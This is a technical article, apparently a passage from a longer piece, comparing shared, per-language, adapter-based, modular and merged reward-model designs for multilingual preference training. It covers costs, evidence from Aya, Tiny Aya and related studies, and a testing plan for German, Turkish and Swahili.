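The choice of judge mattered as much as any of these steps. Aya Expanse's win rate against Gemma was 9.3 points higher with the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge than with GPT-4o, so Dang, Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o.

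They do not describe the reward model's training data or report its accuracy in any language. They also do not vary the reward model, so their results, like those of the 2024 study, support only the limited conclusion that one reward model, used at several stages, can help produce a strong policy in 23 fairly well-resourced languages.

### Tiny Aya: more languages, less preference training

Cohere's Tiny Aya covers about 70 languages, including ten African ones such as Swahili, Hausa and Igbo. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, March 2026) describes one global model and three regional variants, each with 3.35 billion parameters.

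The main text of the report does not mention a reward model, so it doesn't show how well one worked in these languages. Cohere generated much of the fine-tuning data by having three large language models each write an answer in the target language. One of them, Cohere's Command A, then compared the three answers and combined their best parts into a new one. Command A therefore judged answers, but it produced text instead of the score a reward model would give.

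Preference training became a small final step, used only for the global model. It taught the model its name and which languages it supports, while keeping it safe across languages. Salamanca and colleagues kept the step short so that the model would not lose other skills and developers could adapt it more easily. They do not say how the preferred answers were chosen.

The regional variants began as separate fine-tuned models:

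| Variant | Languages in its regional training data | Strongest in |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Europe, West Asia and Africa | Africa and West Asia |
| Fire | South Asia | South Asia |
| Water | Europe, West Asia and Asia-Pacific | Asia-Pacific and Europe |

All three mixtures included English. Cohere then merged each regional model with the global one because regional training alone could weaken safety and instruction-following.

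Specialization helped most in translation from English. On ChrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, the average gain over the global model was 5.5 points for South Asian languages and 1.7 for African languages. But the specialized Earth model was less safe than the global model. Across ten languages, Earth responded safely to 87.8% of risky prompts on average and 77.5% in its worst language, compared with 91.1% and 87.0% for the global model.

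These are differences between policies, and mostly between their supervised fine-tuning data. They provide no evidence for or against regional reward models.

Tiny Aya's results suggest that a model can do well in lower-resource languages with very little preference training. On grade-school mathematics in African languages, the global model got 39.2% right, against 17.6% for Gemma 3 4B and 20.9% for Qwen3.5 4B. Both of those models did better than Tiny Aya on average across all 35 languages tested, however. On open-ended requests in 66 languages, Tiny Aya scored 86.9 out of 100, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and its scores varied much less between languages than its competitors' scores did.

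*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), an outside evaluation, is less favorable. It reports that Tiny Aya is strongly skewed towards the highest-resource languages and does poorly in low- and mid-resource ones. The evaluation measures knowledge of language itself, and some of its languages, such as Belarusian and Bhojpuri, are not on Tiny Aya's supported list. Both results can be true, but good open-ended answers in 66 languages don't guarantee good command of all of them.

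Salamanca and colleagues also stopped using win rates to guide development. An early version of Tiny Aya won more than 90% of comparisons with Gemma 3 4B in Welsh simply because it answered in Welsh, and these wins raised its average regardless of the quality of the answers. They instead had the judge rate each answer separately for accuracy, instruction-following, coherence and fluency. The same problem with win rates probably affects some of the 2024 study's comparisons with other companies' models, such as a 97% win rate over Mistral 7B in Greek. It is less of a concern for the main results, because the opponent there was Aya 23, which could already write in all 23 languages.

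## What each design costs, and designs in between

Cohere used one reward model for all 23 Aya languages. Training a separate model for each language would take more of some resources, but not all.

### Storage and computation

Suppose every reward model has eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and the developer tries five learning rates whenever it trains one.

| | One shared model | 23 separate models |
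|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 184 billion |
| Storage | 16 GB | 368 GB |
| Computation to train on all pairs once | Same | Same |
| Computation to score one answer | Same | Same |
| Training runs | 5 | 115 |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. If a preference pair averages 1,000 tokens, the 53,300 pairs in English, German, Turkish and Swahili take about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or around two hours on one data-center GPU. Training four separate models would take the same total computation, because they would split the same pairs. The English model would use 75% of it and the Swahili model 0.6%. Scoring also takes the same computation with either design, because only one model processes each answer.

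Storing 368 GB on disk is cheap, but GPU memory is expensive, and the weights alone would need five 80 GB GPUs. A developer who only labels pairs for DPO can load the reward models one at a time, but reinforcement learning on mixed-language batches needs all of them loaded at once.

The larger burden is probably on people's time. The 115 runs use no more computation than the five, since each covers only one language's data, but somebody has to check them all. When a better base model comes out, the developer has to retrain 23 reward models. The developer also needs separate validation pairs for each model to decide when to stop training, and setting aside 100 of the 300 Swahili pairs would leave only 200 for training.

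Translating the training data can increase the number of models even faster. Wu and colleagues used six reward models to cover every combination of source and target among six languages. They also tested translating each source language's ratings into each target language, which required another 30 models.

### Counting judgments

Labels are the other main cost. The Seahorse summaries that Wu and colleagues used came with 54,539 training judgments, ranging from 7,679 in Russian to 14,031 in English. The annotators did more work than these counts suggest, because they answered six questions about each summary, and the reward models used only the answers to the last.

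At a similar scale, a developer with 23 languages might collect 14,000 judgments in English and 8,000 in each of the others. Or it might label English fully, test every language, and add 2,000 judgments only where accuracy is poor. That amount gave most of the improvement in the decision models that Du and colleagues fine-tuned. If six languages need extra data, the totals are:

| Judgments | Label every language | English plus six top-ups |
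|---|---|---|
| English training data | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Other training data | 176,000 | 12,000 |
| Test data, 1,000 per language | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Total | 213,000 | 49,000 |

The second plan needs less than a quarter as many judgments, and almost half of them are for testing. Reducing the number of test judgments would be risky, because without a test in each language the developer would not know which six languages need help.

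Separate reward models more or less require the first plan, since 2,000 judgments is not much data for training a model on its own. A shared model can use either plan.

### What each design shares

Several designs fall between one shared model and 23 separate ones, with languages sharing some weights but not others. The table gives rough sizes for 23 languages and an eight-billion-parameter base model.

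| Design | What each language has to itself | Total storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring heads | The output layer, about 4,000 weights | 16 GB |
| Low-rank adapters | About 42 million added weights | 18 GB |
| Language modules | About 200 million added weights | 26 GB |
| Language-family models | Nothing within a family; a whole network per family | 192 GB |
| Merged model | Nothing, once the developer has averaged the weights | 16 GB |

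With **separate scoring heads**, each language has its own final layer, which turns the shared network's internal vector into a score. A Turkish head can give politeness more weight than the English head does, but only if the shared network represents politeness in Turkish.

**Low-rank adapters.** LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, a rank-16 adapter for it has $16(m+n)$ weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each. Their rows and columns add up to 81,920 per layer, so an adapter for all of them has 16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. It takes up 84 MB, and 23 such adapters take up less than 2 GB.

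**Language modules** are small extra layers inside the network, with one set per language. The estimate in the table assumes the same proportion of added weights as in X-MOD, a 2022 language model described below.

**Language-family models.** Aya's languages include five Romance, four Slavic, three Germanic, two Semitic and two Indo-Iranian. The other seven, including Greek, Turkish and Korean, have no close relative in the set. A developer training one model per branch would need 12 models, seven of which would each cover only one language.

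**Merging.** The developer averages the weights of several models trained from the same starting point, as Cohere did with its Aya policies.

Any design that gives languages their own heads, adapters or networks can put their scores on different scales, as fully separate reward models do.

### Evidence on adapters

Adapters are the cheapest way to give each language a substantial number of its own weights, but a shared adapter sometimes works better. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) compares the two on a task about matching the values of different cultures:

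| Test data | One adapter per language | One shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| Indonesian | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| Sinhala | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| Average | 77.0% | 79.6% |

Indonesian and Sinhala did better on values with the shared adapter, even though one might expect separate training to help most there. However, the models picked answer labels and did not score free-form text.

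Per-language adapters are easier to extend. *Incremental Multilingual Text2Cypher with Adapter Combination* (2026), which is about turning questions into database queries, uses them to add languages without retraining the whole model. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that switching between translation adapters can compete with full fine-tuning, but that merging them brought performance close to zero. A developer who chooses adapters should therefore keep them separate and load the right one for each answer.

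Rank 16 may also be more than necessary. Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, trained adapters on web text with Llama 3.1 8B and got the best overall results at rank 2, the lowest they tried. Some of their designs used a router, a small network that decides which of several adapters to apply, but none of these consistently beat plain LoRA. Languages that the base model handled badly tended to gain the most. However, all 14 of the larger runs, on 96 or 200 languages, made reading comprehension worse, typically by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The adapters learned to predict text, not preferences, but the results are a reason to test a new adapter on more than the task it was trained for.

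### A shared start for reward models

Lin and colleagues come closest to testing an intermediate design on reward models. They trained a reward model on several languages, then adapted it to a new language with as few as 100 preference pairs. They used LoRA with their BLOOM models to save memory.

Ordinary pooling looks for weights that work well across all the training languages. Lin and colleagues instead looked for weights that work well in each language after a small amount of further training in it. This method, called meta-learning, minimizes

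$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k\big(\phi-\alpha\nabla L_k(\phi)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the reward model's weights, $L_k$ is the Bradley-Terry loss in language $k$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step. Each update needs one gradient for the trial step and another after it, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

With 100 pairs in the target language, policies trained with the meta-learned reward models had higher win rates than the baselines in every target language. With 8,000 pairs or more, they still beat policies whose reward models were trained only on the target language, but were only competitive with policies whose reward models started from ordinary pooling. The meta-learning pipeline also included multilingual training before the reward model stage, so the gains may not all come from the reward model.

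The detailed results for DPO, which trains no separate reward model, show a similar pattern. These are win rates against an untrained BLOOM 7.1B, and every model had its final training on the target language:

| Target language and pairs | No other languages | Pooled start | Meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 100 | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Catalan, 100 | 50.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Romanian, 100 | 57.3% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
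| French, 40,000 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Catalan, 40,000 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 68.2% |
| Romanian, 40,000 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 67.3% |

Starting from other languages helped even with 40,000 target-language pairs, but with that much data ordinary pooling did better than meta-learning. A reward model trained on the full preference dataset scored the answers, so these results don't show that people would prefer them. The preference data also came from Okapi, in which ChatGPT ranked English translations of the answers.

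When Lin and colleagues adapted to French, starting from four other Romance languages worked no better than starting from Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. This is another reason to doubt that reward models should be grouped by language family.

### Modules and experts in language models

The larger experiments on intermediate designs trained language models to predict text, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

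Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, built X-MOD, which has 270 million shared weights and a module of seven million for each language. Each input passes through only one language's module, so adding languages does not slow the model down. They compared it with a model in which all languages share one module, after pretraining both on 60 languages:

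| Test | Shared module | X-MOD |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names (F1) | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| XNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Answering questions, XQuAD (F1) | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Answering questions, MLQA (F1) | 64.2 | 66.7 |

Swahili gained 4.8 points on XNLI and 16.2 on finding names, more than the average. The 60 modules make X-MOD about two and a half times as large in total, so part of the improvement may come from extra capacity. With only 13 languages and a shorter training run, the shared model was slightly ahead.

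Pfeiffer and colleagues fine-tuned X-MOD's shared weights on English examples, then swapped in the module for each test language. A developer could likewise train a reward model on English preferences and switch to the Turkish module to score Turkish answers. But this requires a base model that had modules from the start. When Pfeiffer and colleagues added adapters to an ordinary model after pretraining, it performed about the same as without them. They concluded that adapters added later cannot undo interference from pretraining, although they tried only one training schedule.

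In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained full copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model, called experts, on different groups of languages. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so lower is better.

With 21 billion training tokens in total, one model trained on all 16 languages averaged 12.7. Eight experts, each trained on two structurally similar languages, averaged 11.8 and did better than the single model in every language. In a comparison with half as many tokens, one expert per language did worse than one per pair in every language except Swahili, which the method had paired with Vietnamese.

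The gains on other tasks were small. Without examples in the prompt, the paired experts scored 57.8% at choosing the right ending for a story, compared with 56.1% for the single model, and were no better on XNLI. Blevins and colleagues say the main extra requirement is storage, since eight experts have eight times as many weights as one model.

### Specialization in a 2026 model

*Specializing Without Forgetting* (Ahuja and Blevins, 2026) compares three of these designs using Gemma 3 4B: a single model with continued pretraining on 32 languages from five families, a separate expert trained for each family, and a merged model made by averaging the five experts' weights.

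| Measure | Gemma 3 4B before | Single model | Family experts | Merged experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.2 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.9% | 60.2% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Translation (ChrF) | 33.3 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 47.3 |
| Reading comprehension, 22 related languages left out of training | 65.2% | 53.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% |

The single model lost almost 10 points on reading comprehension, while the family experts lost almost nothing. But the single model was trained with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and a different stopping rule, so sharing weights between families may not have caused the loss.

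The translation results also have a problem, because the Austronesian expert left 57.5% of its translations empty. Without the Austronesian languages, the experts average 48.9 and the single model 53.3, so the single model still translated better, but its lead is about half what it is with them included.

Merging preserved reading comprehension, probably because it undid much of the training. Averaging five experts applies only a fifth of each one's changes to the starting weights. That also explains why perplexity improved much less in the merged model than in the experts. Merging reward models could likewise undo much of what they had learned about Turkish preferences, so the developer would have to compare the merged model with the unmerged ones.

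Family experts or merging might work better for reward models, because scoring an answer seems closer to reading comprehension than to translation. But training on 53,300 preference pairs would change a model much less than training on billions of tokens of web text, so there may be little forgetting to prevent.

### A choice for German, Turkish and Swahili

The developer with 40,000 English, 10,000 German, 3,000 Turkish and 300 Swahili pairs could start by training one reward model on a strong multilingual base, using the English, German and Turkish pairs not set aside for testing. The Swahili pairs are too few to split between training and testing, so the developer uses them all for testing. This plan is cheap, and every language can benefit from the English pairs. The developer can then test whether any language needs a different design, preferably on prompts and answers that native speakers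 wrote.

| Language | What to compare with the shared model | Measurement | When to change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | An English-only reward model | Accuracy on 1,000 German pairs | If the two are level, stop buying German labels |
| Turkish | The shared model plus a Turkish adapter | Accuracy on 1,000 Turkish pairs, then human choices between answers | If the adapter leads on both, use it |
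| Swahili | Guessing | Accuracy on all 300 Swahili pairs | If it is below about 56%, try another base model |

For German, the main decision is whether to keep paying for German ratings. Wu and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding them to English ones, so a reward model trained only on English ratings might do just as well.

Turkish has enough data to train an adapter on 2,000 pairs and test it on 1,000. Suppose the two reward models disagree on 100 of the test pairs. The adapter would need to be right on about 60 of those, a lead of two percentage points overall, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Since accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality, the developer should also have each reward model pick the best of several answers to the same prompts. Turkish speakers then need to judge only the prompts where the picks differ.

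Even with all 300 Swahili pairs in the test, a model that guesses will usually score between 44% and 56%. If the shared model is no better than guessing, the base model may not know enough Swahili, and a separate reward model on the same base would have the same weakness. If the shared model does better, the next step is to buy about 2,000 more pairs and add them to the pool.
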